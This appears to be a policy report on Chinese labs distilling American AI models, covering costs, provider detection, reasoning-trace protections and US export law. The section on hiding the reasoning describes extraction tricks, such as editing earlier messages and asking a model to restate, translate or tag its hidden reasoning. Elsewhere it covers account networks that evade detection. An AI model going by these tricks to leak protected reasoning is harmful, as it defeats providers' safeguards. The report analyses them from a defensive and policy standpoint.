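Using another company's model as a grader also requires dependable access throughout training. A lab can reuse saved answers, but it must send out each new batch of its student model's attempts for grading. Hong and colleagues' small experiment produced over 130,000 attempts. A lab that buys transcripts from resellers, as Anthropic says SenseTime did, can copy Claude but gets no grades for its own model's work. Written corrections, which *EvoOPD* (2026) uses instead of grades, also require continued access,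 because the most useful kind of correction changes as the student improves.

Nathan Lambert, who has trained open models at the Allen Institute for AI, doubts that Chinese labs do much of this with the best American models. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* he calls it extremely unlikely that DeepSeek used its 150,000 exchanges with Claude, which were spread across many accounts, in a live training run. In the later *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he adds that model graders are unreliable and that nobody could afford to use Fable this way.

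Lambert says that copied answers give a model a start in a new domain, but that a long period of filtering data and reinforcement learning must follow. Beren, a researcher at the American AI company Zyphra, agrees. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), he says copied reasoning mostly serves as a "cold start", because a model that never solves a problem gets no reward to learn from. DeepSeek's R1 paper showed that a base model could learn to reason without this step, from reinforcement learning alone, though less efficiently and with odder results. Beren thinks the hard parts are building varied practice tasks and stopping the model from cheating on them, and that a lab has to develop this expertise for itself. Zyphra also distils other companies' models, so he has practical experience with distillation and some reason to play down its importance.

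However, DeepSeek's small student models did no reinforcement learning of their own and still picked up much of what R1 had gained from it. Copying can therefore pass on the results of another lab's reinforcement learning, at least to a fairly large student, although a lab that wants to surpass the model it copies will usually have to do its own.

### What the answers cost

Suppose a lab collects 16 million exchanges, about the total Anthropic reported in February, and each answer is 2,000 tokens long. At an assumed $15 per million output tokens, the resulting 32 billion tokens would cost $480,000. This leaves out the charge for reading the prompts and the discounts that resellers offer.

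The answers may well have been longer. Writing on Interconnects, Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives a total of 150 billion to 400 billion tokens and a cost of $2.3 million to $6 million at the same price. He thought that much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. Olmo 3, a model from his own institute, used a fine-tuning dataset of 20 billion tokens.

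A Chinese lab could generate the same volume of text more cheaply with a Chinese model. DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens for V4 Pro this spring, according to an evaluation by CAISI (2026), so 32 billion tokens would cost about $111,000. A lab that chooses Claude pays roughly four times as much for better answers. It also avoids using its own chips. Lambert argues that a lab short of chips but not money can use an American API as extra computing power, which is easier to get than smuggled hardware.

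Labs can also get answers from human experts, but this costs far more. American labs pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor billions of dollars to have specialists solve problems and write down their reasoning, which Beren describes as distilling from people. If each problem took a specialist one hour at $50, a million worked solutions would cost $50 million. A model could write a million answers of 2,000 tokens for $30,000. The model's answers would be worse in some fields, and American labs presumably pay specialists for the things that models still get wrong.

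A frontier training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and CNAS cites a projection by Epoch AI that the cost will pass $1 billion by 2027. The $480,000 spent on answers is less than half a percent of the cost of even a $100 million run, but a lab that buys the answers still has to do a training run.

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. At $15 per million tokens, 32 billion tokens would add less than a tenth to that figure. The agencies may have meant what it would have cost DeepSeek to produce such data itself. The figure is misleading in any case because, as DeepSeek had said, it covers only the final training run and not the research and experiments before it.

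### How much training does copying replace?

Epoch AI has made the most careful public attempt to measure the saving, but its evidence is thin. It inferred from the models DeepSeek distilled from R1 that copying R1 had saved several times the pre-training compute for a given score on GPQA, and hundreds of times or more on MATH. The large difference between the two tests suggests that distillation mostly improves a model at whatever the examples cover.

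To estimate distillation's effect on general ability, Epoch looked at models that perform well on many tests. Olmo 3, whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Other improvements contributed to that result, so Epoch treats the sixfold saving as an upper limit on distillation's effect. OpenAI's "mini" models are plausibly several times smaller than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet human judges preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time, though the smaller models do worse at recalling facts. Epoch concluded that distillation could let a lab get close to the frontier with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less.

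Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, so distillation would have to be worth about a tenfold increase in compute to offset the disadvantage. If it were worth a threefold increase, a tenfold shortage would be equivalent to one of a little over threefold. That would help the Chinese labs considerably but leave them well short of parity.

### Is extraction the core of Chinese progress?

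From the campaigns' "sheer scale" and sophistication, the agencies' September advisory infers that distillation pays off. It adds that labs which distil have much shorter development times and lower costs. CNAS argues similarly that these capable companies, in a fiercely competitive market, would be making "a remarkable strategic error" if they put so much into something that didn't pay off.

Collecting another model's answers surely pays off for a lab, but the gain need not be large. At the prices above, a campaign of 16 million exchanges costs less than a few senior engineers, so a lab would run one even for a fairly small improvement. A large campaign shows that the answers are worth more to the lab than they cost, but they could still be a small part of what goes into a model.

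CNAS also cites a researcher at Fudan University who said that Chinese companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". It adds that China has a smaller industry supplying expert-written data than the United States, which may mean that Chinese labs get such data from American models instead. Beren accepts that they do, because it is cheaper, but thinks China has enough specialists to build such an industry quickly. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* likewise predicts a temporary setback if access ended, worst for independent labs and milder for large companies with their own data.

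There is a little evidence of what happens when access gets harder. If better safeguards helped delay Z.AI's GLM-5.5, the company relied to some extent on answers from American models, but the sceptics would also expect a delay of some months.

Bahrad Sokhansanj, writing for Lawfare, points out that DeepSeek's models are among China's strongest despite its tiny share of Anthropic's February count (Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*). Anthropic found far heavier use by DeepSeek in July, which weakens the argument somewhat, but that use came after V4's release and so can't explain how good V4 was. A bigger weakness is that Anthropic can count only what it detects on its own models, and OpenAI has also accused DeepSeek of distillation. DeepSeek could also have learned from Claude indirectly. CNAS notes that once one Chinese lab has learned an American model's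 skills and published the weights, every other lab can distil from those weights.

Other evidence suggests that the best American models aren't always the best teachers. Lambert reports that the leading open projects have struggled to improve their training data by switching to the strongest teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected model often works better. He also thinks, contrary to the White House and the agencies, that Fable 5 came out too late to have affected Kimi K3.

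Even some advocates of penalties are unsure how much labs gain. Wildeford and Bearman call the amount of capability transferred "unclear and disputed". *AI Distillation Attacks*, from IAPS, the institute where Bearman works, warns that a teacher model's outputs can interact unpredictably with a student's earlier training, and that distillation may not help with reinforcement learning. Hong and colleagues' experiment suggests the caveat about reinforcement learning is too broad, because a teacher can grade a student's attempts. IAPS still recommends action as a precaution.

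Chinese labs also do original work. The reinforcement learning algorithm that Hong and colleagues used, GRPO, came from DeepSeek. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) argues that China's open models, which developers everywhere build on, have helped its labs innovate close to the frontier despite their shortage of chips. By March, other developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Qwen.

The public evidence supports a more modest claim than the agencies make. Distillation is a cheap and effective way to get a model started in a new field, and it probably saves labs a good deal of compute, but nobody has publicly shown that it is the core of their progress.

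### What the gap between American and Chinese models can show

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones vary with the test. This spring, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier, level with GPT-5. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 looked about as good as American models that were only two months old. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, was similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December.

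Kimi K3 divided opinion more sharply. Soon after its release in July, it tied with GPT-5.6 Sol in the text ranking on Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers (Axios, *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*, 2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute said China had caught up (Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought K3 was at least four months behind, probably six, and did better on benchmarks than in practice (*On Kimi K3*). British and American government testers found it significantly weaker than the latest frontier models at cyber tasks (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

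Chinese models tend to do worse on tests that their developers could not have prepared for. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software problems, V4 scored 74% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI built and keeps private, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. GLM-5.2 scored 75% on SWE-Bench Verified and 42% on PortBench.

Distillation would produce this pattern if the student models had copied particular skills without the general ability behind them. Kratsios has made a similar prediction, calling distilled capabilities "fragile foundations" (Axios). But a lab could get the same result without using answers from American models if it tuned its models to well-known benchmarks or used its scarce chips on the skills customers pay for. CNAS, which believes distillation matters a great deal, concedes that outsiders can't tell these explanations apart.

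The size of the American lead over time doesn't show how much distillation helped either. SCSP presents the extraction campaigns alongside a chart of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks. The lead fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out, and then grew to 9 by November 2025. A later comparison put Fable 5 at 163 and K3 at 158. SCSP acknowledges that convergence does not establish causation, and the dates fit a causal explanation poorly. The agencies say the campaigns were under way by late 2024 at the latest, but most of the narrowing had happened by around then, and the gap widened during the following year of heavy distillation. Distillation may still have helped, because earlier campaigns might have gone unnoticed and American labs were adding compute quickly, which could have widened the gap anyway.

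Researchers can look for signs that one model was trained on another's output. Lee, Zhou and colleagues, in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, propose a way to measure how heavily a model has drawn on others, partly by examining its answers about its own identity. Lambert says that fine-tuning on Claude's text is why some Chinese models claim to be Claude. Such signs can show where some of the training text came from, but not how much that text improved the model.

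Measuring the gain directly would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. Only the labs have the base models and the data, and at frontier scale each run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Sokhansanj instead wants CAISI to study whether distillation improves dangerous capabilities in particular, and whether open-weight models already offer the same help. CNAS suggests controlled experiments on smaller models, which would at least provide reference points, though it warns that the results might not apply to the largest models.

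## What do providers already do to control who uses their models?

American developers began restricting access to their models well before the US government began to address distillation, and most of the restrictions are still voluntary. Developers decide which countries to serve, which customers to accept and how much of a model's work a customer may see.

### Countries, owners and terms

The oldest control is a list of countries. Anthropic already refused to serve companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran before it tightened its rules in 2025, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). OpenAI also leaves China off its list of supported countries, and in July 2024 it began blocking API requests from unlisted places. Google does not offer its Gemini API in mainland China. These lists keep out customers who don't hide where they are, but most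 of what a proxy service sells is a way to hide it. For example, a customer who connects through a server in Singapore and pays with a Singaporean card looks like any other customer in Singapore.

Since September 2025 Anthropic has restricted access by ownership as well as location. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) announced a ban on any organisation controlled through its ownership from an unsupported region, wherever it operates. The ban includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a region. A Singapore software firm wholly owned by a Beijing company therefore cannot buy access, even if all its staff and servers are in Singapore. A firm that is 30% owned by a Chinese company presumably can, unless that company controls it in another way, such as through special voting shares.

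Anthropic mainly argued that the law in countries like China can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever they operate. It also mentioned distillation. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reported that an executive told the Financial Times the company wanted to curb Beijing's use of its technology for military and intelligence purposes.

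The ban could cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025), which called it the first public move of its kind by a major American AI company. It did not stop the extraction campaigns, since the operators whom Anthropic linked to Alibaba made their 28.8 million exchanges through fake accounts more than seven months later. A provider can enforce an ownership rule only if it knows who owns its customers, so the ban probably did more to remove Chinese-owned firms that had bought access openly than to stop operators who hid their identity.

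Contracts also limit what customers may do with the answers. Google's terms for the Gemini API, like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, forbid customers from using the service to develop competing models. This clause won't deter a lab that already uses false names, but it gives the provider clear grounds to close the account.

### Verification and vetted access

In April 2025 OpenAI introduced organisation verification for developers who wanted to use its most advanced models through the API. Someone at the organisation has to show a government identity document from a country that OpenAI supports, and each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. This makes a large network of accounts harder to run, because the operator needs many people's documents. But an identity document does not show who owns the organisation or whose prompts pass through its account.

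Anthropic has strengthened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups. It said that operators most often exploited these routes to set up fraudulent accounts, presumably because the routes offer discounts or looser restrictions.

The strictest control is to keep a model off general sale. Anthropic first offered its Claude Mythos model to selected organisations under Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing security flaws. It later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. The company was mainly worried about cyberattacks, but restricting access also prevents labs that can't query the model from distilling it. Each added organisation means more staff with access and more credentials that somebody could steal, and a developer that has to earn back its research costs can't keep its best models off the market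 for long.

Developers have less control when they sell through cloud platforms. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude to their cloud customers, and the platform usually opens the account and sends the bill. A platform's policy can also differ from the developer's. When OpenAI blocked API traffic from China in 2024, Microsoft said eligible Chinese customers of its Azure cloud could still use OpenAI's models in data centres outside the country. Anthropic has found networks of fraudulent accounts spread across its own API and other companies' clouds, so banning an account on one does not close the others.

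### Telling bulk collection from heavy use

To identify distillers, Anthropic looks for the kind of repetition that exposed the February campaigns, because volume alone isn't enough. Its example is a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning. Any business might send that prompt once, but if hundreds of accounts keep sending variations of it, they are probably being used to build a dataset.

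The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommended further signals in their September advisory, many of them about the account rather than the prompt. The table lists the signals that CyberInsider and SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describe, alongside honest customers who could trigger them.

| Signal | Honest customer who might trigger it |
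|---|---|
| Business-scale traffic from a consumer subscription | A freelancer running several coding agents at once |
| A new account that reaches its limit immediately | A company moving its software from another provider |
| Automated activity around the clock | A customer-service system |
| One account in use from many internet addresses | A small team sharing a login |
| Thousands of queries on a single topic | A law firm sorting documents |
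| Frequent switching between models | A researcher comparing them |

The content of a request can be just as ambiguous. A lab can learn from a stronger model by having it criticise reasoning or explain how it graded an answer. The Frontier Model Forum points out that these methods also have harmless uses, and companies that test their own AI products routinely make such requests.

Links between accounts are better evidence. Anthropic noticed that the accounts it attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods, followed identical patterns and sent coordinated traffic. It thought the operators were spreading the load to send more requests without attracting attention. A provider can link any two accounts that share a card, a registration pattern or a prompt template, and examine the resulting groups. An honest customer may share one of these features with a stranger, but it is hard to find an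 innocent explanation for a few hundred accounts splitting one job.

Labs have adapted to these controls. Moonshot used several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognise as a single operation. According to the agencies, Chinese companies also automatically strip identifying details from their requests and switch to another route when a provider blocks one.

When an account is flagged, Anthropic's investigators review what it was doing and how, try to work out who is behind it, and then ban the accounts involved, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*. The company has banned tens of thousands of accounts for distillation, some of them less than two hours after an attack began. OpenAI closes whole networks at once, and since the summer it has sometimes banned tens of thousands of accounts in a week, according to 凤凰网's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). The number of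 bans is a better measure of effort than of success, because operators replace the accounts they lose. Banning by network can also cut off honest customers who share an address or a reseller with a distiller.

### False alarms

Distillers are rare among customers, which makes even an accurate detector unreliable. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts and 24,000 of them are fraudulent, about the number Anthropic reported in February. Its detector catches 95% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the honest ones:

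Fraudulent accounts flagged: 24,000 × 0.95 = 22,800

Honest accounts flagged: 9,976,000 × 0.005 = 49,880

Fewer than one in three flags are correct, so a provider that banned every flagged account would ban more than two honest customers for each distiller.

Even if the detector found all 24,000 of the distillers' fraudulent accounts, the share of correct flags would rise only from 31% to 32%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 0.5% to 0.1% instead would raise it to 70%.

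A second check on different evidence also helps. Suppose investigators look for links between the flagged accounts and correctly identify 90% of the fraudulent ones, but wrongly judge 2% of the honest ones to be fraudulent. The provider would then ban 20,520 fraudulent accounts and about 1,000 honest ones, so 95% of its bans would be right, although 3,480 fraudulent accounts would stay open. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but an honest firm that tests AI models through dozens of staff accounts might well be flagged by both.

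### Hiding the reasoning

Providers can also make the data a distiller collects less useful, mainly by protecting the model's full chain of thought. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes one attempt to extract it, which began in the first week of July. The operators manipulated their conversations with the model so that it would reproduce the protected reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database.

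Such tricks are possible because a model often needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long task, so the API carries that reasoning forward in hidden form. After asking the model to repair some code, a customer could edit the earlier messages and then ask the model to spell out its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's API now drops the hidden reasoning when anyone edits an earlier message. Classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) also check the instructions a model sends to outside tools, in case it writes its reasoning there (O'Shei, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, 2026).

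*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许) describes similar measures at Anthropic. With two recent Claude models, API accounts opened after 31 August cannot edit the conversation history. Older models cannot read the reasoning of newer ones, and classifiers block requests to translate earlier reasoning into another language or to write it inside particular tags. Accounts that keep trying get tighter usage limits. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for blocked requests if the safeguard that blocked them has a false-alarm rate below 0.1%.

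Google has said less about its defences. Its threat researchers reported in February that someone had sent more than 100,000 prompts to make Gemini write out its full reasoning. They said Google's systems had recognised the attack in real time.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic report large improvements. OpenAI published its results in *Combatting adversarial distillation* on 20 November. It had six AI models attack its defences, and their attempts to extract reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. These are averages, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), so the best attack may have succeeded more often. At 0.2%, a million attempts would still yield about 2,000 pieces of reasoning, compared with 540,000 at 54.0%. Those 2,000 would be enough for a small fine-tuning set, if attackers could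 make a million attempts before OpenAI banned them.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence from real traffic that the company's methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. This figure measures the drop in reasoning tokens extracted, according to a quotation in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), so it doesn't show that distillers collect fewer ordinary answers. Anthropic also can't count extraction that it fails to recognise, and part of the drop could come from labs that found harder-to-detect methods.

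How much this matters depends on how much better full reasoning is than summaries for training a student model. Anthropic trained a student on full reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8, and it scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software problems, compared with 71.8% when trained on summaries. OpenAI ran a similar comparison and found that students trained on the exact reasoning did better on cybersecurity tests and kept their lead after a light round of reinforcement learning.

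Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that researchers usually test a defence straight after distillation, although a real lab would go on to train its model with reinforcement learning. When they added that step, some defences that had seemed effective failed. Simple attacks using data easily available from current APIs improved the student model's reasoning as much as attacks that extracted the full hidden reasoning. Javaheri and colleagues conclude that a defence probably won't work if it leaks enough to reconstruct the reasoning approximately, which a good summary may well do.

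The two findings may differ because OpenAI did only a little reinforcement learning afterwards. If so, hiding the reasoning mainly makes a lab use more computing power, which helps somewhat against labs that are short of chips. It helps less against a lab that uses Claude to grade its own model's attempts, because the grades are useful without the hidden reasoning.

These controls also affect honest customers. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to supervise autonomous agents, because it often gives the first sign that an agent is going wrong. Some developers have had to rewrite software that edited the conversation history. Anthropic says its classifiers' false alarm rate is below 0.1%, but Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) notes that Anthropic can still block a legitimate request and charge for it.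 If the rate were 0.1% per request and errors were independent, a customer who sent 1,000 requests would have a 63% chance of at least one wrongful block.

### Altered answers and watermarks

The agencies behind the September advisory want providers to go further by secretly changing the answers they give suspected distillers. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, calls this their most striking recommendation and notes that it applies to requests a provider is highly confident are malicious. A provider could make the model reason less deeply, vary its style, have it reach the right answer by another route, or pass the request to a weaker model. The agencies advise against telling the suspects, who would then look for a way around the changes, but want providers to inform safety researchers and outside evaluators.

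Providers may not be able to keep such countermeasures secret for long. The NSA, CISA and FBI warn that the labs have sophisticated systems for checking answer quality and detecting them. A lab can send the same test questions through several accounts and drop any account that gets worse answers. Changes small enough to escape this check will probably do little damage to the student model, unless it trains on a very large number of altered answers.

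A wrongly suspected business that loses its account knows about it and can complain, but one that quietly receives weaker answers has fewer ways to find out. It may release faulty software, or publish a benchmark score that is too low, and blame the model. With the detector in the example above, a provider that altered answers for every flagged account would do this to 49,880 honest customers, or about 1,000 with the second check. SecureWorld adds that now the advisory has made the practice public, any heavy user may wonder whether a disappointing answer was deliberate. Returning a correct answer with different reasoning would do honest customers the least harm, but it would still give the distiller something useful.

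A provider can watermark its model's answers without making them worse, by slightly favouring certain words in a pattern that readers won't notice but a statistical test can find. Google has used one such system, SynthID, in its Gemini app since 2024. A model trained on enough watermarked text can pick up the same pattern, so a watermark may help to prove distillation, but only after the lab has gained from it. Rewriting the text weakens the pattern, and translating it, as the Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers did with o1's answers, would probably remove most watermarks based on word choice.

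### Why companies want help

"No company can solve this alone", Anthropic wrote in February. Part of the difficulty is that resellers hide who their customers are and a lab can divide its work between several developers. For example, if a lab spread 900,000 prompts evenly over Claude, GPT and Gemini, with 300 accounts on each, each account would send only 1,000 prompts and each developer would see only a third of the campaign. Companies can warn each other about such traffic, but each still has to recognise the part sent to its own models.

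Misuse is even harder to detect when a lab buys transcripts of conversations with a model, as Anthropic says SenseTime did. The original requests may have come from programmers doing ordinary work, so the traffic would not look suspicious. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, suggests that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop, but calls such purchases an "elusive vector". A developer that discovers a sale can ban the reseller but can't recall the transcripts.

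Strict controls also cost providers money, because distillers are paying customers. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by refusing their traffic, which came to trillions of tokens. At $15 per million output tokens, each trillion would have brought in $15 million, or less if many of the tokens were in prompts. That is probably less than the loss from the ownership rule, but a company with weaker finances might not accept either loss. Anthropic admits that the industry's incentives often favour doing nothing.

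Anthropic has urged other developers and platforms to build defences similar to its own, 许 reports, because a lab that it shuts out can take its business to a provider with weaker protection. OpenAI has gone further and asked Congress for legislation and stronger export controls, according to 凤凰网.

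## Does US export law cover access to a model, and could it?

US export law would generally allow Anthropic to sell access to Claude to a company in Beijing, but Anthropic refuses under its own policy. The Export Administration Regulations restrict the movement of "items", which means goods, software and technology, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has long held that a customer who uses a program over the internet has not received it. A rule that took effect in November 2026 narrowed this position for large amounts of rented computing power. A bill that has passed the House would let BIS go much further.

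### What BIS counts as an export

Most exports involve something leaving the United States, such as a crate of chips, an emailed design or a program's code. BIS also counts making software available for download abroad as an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The regulations also cover "reexports", when an item moves from one foreign country to another, and "in-country transfers", when its user or use changes within a foreign country. Whether any of these needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, its recipient and its intended use.

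Cloud computing did not fit this scheme well, because the customer uses a machine that stays where it is. In a January 2009 advisory opinion responding to a company's question, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) concluded that providing customers with computing capacity to store data or run programs is a service and not by itself an export, although sending them controlled software would be an export. According to Nixon Peabody (2011), another law firm, this put the burden of compliance on cloud users, not providers. For example, if a customer stores controlled blueprints on a rented server and opens them abroad, the customer would normally need the licence.

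In 2014 another company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) about online stores whose customers use a program in the cloud without downloading it, and BIS (2014) extended its earlier reasoning to them. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* illustrates the problem with Adobe Photoshop, which a foreigner can use on an American server just as if it were on their own hard drive. BIS nevertheless saw no export. Its position has been that a company may host commercial software in the United States for foreign users if they cannot download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology.

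DeButts (2014) wrote that this opinion, the third from BIS on cloud services, completed the guidance on how cloud companies could legally serve customers abroad. The companies that asked for the opinions wanted to rent out servers and sell ordinary software. They did not ask about a program whose answers could help a customer build a competing program.

### What this means for a lab in Beijing

Suppose an engineer at a lab in Beijing sends a faulty function to an American model that runs in a data centre in Virginia. The model sends back a few lines of repaired code, but its weights stay in the data centre. On the reasoning of the 2014 opinion, the developer has exported no software, because the repaired code is new text and not a copy of the program that wrote it. The result is the same if the lab sends ten million prompts and trains its own model on the answers.

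A model's answer could itself be an export if it contained controlled technology. For example, a developer might breach export law if its model explained an unpublished process for making a restricted type of chip. But the known extraction campaigns mostly collected code, reasoning and grades, and very little of that is likely to be controlled.

Putting a lab on the Entity List would not by itself bring its access to a model under export controls, because the list restricts the supply of items and the developer is supplying a service. A lab that opens accounts under false names breaks the developer's terms and may well commit fraud, but the developer does not make an unlicensed export by answering the lab's queries.

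The service exemption has limits. Companies that host software need not police everyone who uses it, but they remain responsible for what they know, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*. In 2025 BIS warned that giving access to advanced chips for training AI models could require a licence if it might support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China and certain other countries (Baker McKenzie 2026). The same "catch-all" controls might apply to a developer that knowingly let a Chinese military intelligence unit use its model. Treasury sanctions can also prohibit cloud services to a blocked party, even where the BIS rules do not (Davis Wright Tremaine 2013).

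### The short life of the control on weights

BIS did once create a control on models themselves. In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, it published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also created classification 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. An operation is a single calculation, such as a multiplication. Developers often estimate the total by multiplying the number of parameters (weights) the model uses for each token by the number of training tokens and then by six. A model that used one trillion parameters and trained on 17 trillion tokens would have just crossed the line:

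6 × 10¹² × (1.7 × 10¹³) = 1.02 × 10²⁶

Anyone sending such weights abroad would have needed a licence, whatever the destination. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that BIS would normally have approved applications for companies headquartered in the United States or a short list of allies and partners, such as Japan and Germany, and refused the rest. The rule also covered some foreign models trained on chips or equipment subject to American controls.

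Open-weight models were exempt, because the EAR do not apply to published software and technology. Their publication could also raise the threshold for closed models. If somebody published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, closed models trained with less than that would no longer need a licence, presumably because there is little point in restricting a model when anyone can download a comparable one. But the number of operations is only a rough guide to how good a model is, so a large, mediocre open model could have removed the licence requirement for much better closed ones.

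4E091 controlled the file of a model's weights but not the model's answers, so it would not have stopped a lab in Beijing from querying a model, even if it had been in force. It mattered to developers that wanted to run their models on servers abroad and to anyone who tried to pass the file on.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. The American chipmakers' trade association objected that the government had drafted it without formal consultation and called it "poorly calibrated, uninformed by accurate data" (SIA 2025). That May, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. But the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and Morrison Foerster notes that companies could not be sure which parts still applied. BIS removed 4E091 and most of the rest of the rule on 19 November 2026.

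Closed weights therefore no longer have their own classification. They presumably fall into the EAR's residual category, EAR99, whose items need a licence only for certain recipients, uses and embargoed destinations. If so, an American company could legally send the weights of a closed frontier model to an ordinary commercial customer in China. The law now relies on developers to withhold the weights voluntarily, which the leading ones have strong reasons to do.

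### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The rule that removed 4E091 also introduced the first American licence requirement aimed directly at rented computing power. BIS says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. As an "interim final rule", it took effect immediately, on 19 November, but the public can comment until 19 January 2027. It uses "super intelligence" throughout where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", following an executive order on terminology.

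The trade it addresses is large and fairly open. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies Chinese companies with computing power from Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Renting out the chips from Malaysia was generally legal, but American authorities also suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China itself, which was already illegal without a licence.

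*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), sets out the new section 744.24. Under this section, a company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips when it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to certain foreign companies. The condition applies to the chips, and BIS did not declare remote access itself to be an export. BIS will consider licence applications case by case.

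"Knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer it when a company deliberately avoids finding out. A chip supplier that sells to a new data centre, hears that the centre's main customer will be a "Chinese internet group" and asks nothing further would have trouble claiming it did not know.

The threshold for "significant" is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. This is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working with. Multiplying by the length allows for the fact that chips handle short numbers faster. Nvidia rates its H100, a chip that AI developers have used widely since 2022, at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, leaving out a shortcut for zeros that doubles the advertised speed. The calculation is then:

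TPP of one H100: 989 × 16 = 15,824

Number of H100s at the threshold: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758

Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of roughly 36,000, so about 330 of them would reach the threshold.

A cluster of 758 H100s is far too small to train a frontier model from scratch. At 40% of their rated speed, the chips would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. But fine-tuning on another model's answers takes much less computation. Training a 32-billion-parameter model once on 32 billion tokens, a low estimate of what the campaigns in Anthropic's February disclosure yielded, would take about 6 × 10²¹ operations, or about six hours on the same cluster. The rule can make it much harder for a Chinese lab to rent enough chips to build its base model, but a lab that already has one can stay under the threshold and still train on everything it collects in a large extraction campaign.

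The rule covers companies with headquarters in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", BIS's list of countries under an American arms embargo, which includes China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. It also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based there. A Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba is covered, but a company might not be if its Chinese founders have moved it and its parent company to Singapore. Data centres and chip exporters therefore have to check who owns their customers.

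A Japanese operator might want to buy 2,000 H100s and rent 1,000 of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing lab. The rented chips would have a combined TPP of 15.8 million, so the supplier would need a licence if it knew of the plan. If the operator planned to rent out only 700 chips, with a combined TPP of 11.1 million, the supplier would not need a licence under this section. If the operator bought the chips for Japanese customers and later rented 1,000 of them to the subsidiary, the operator would need a licence at that point, because the rule treats the change of use as a transfer.

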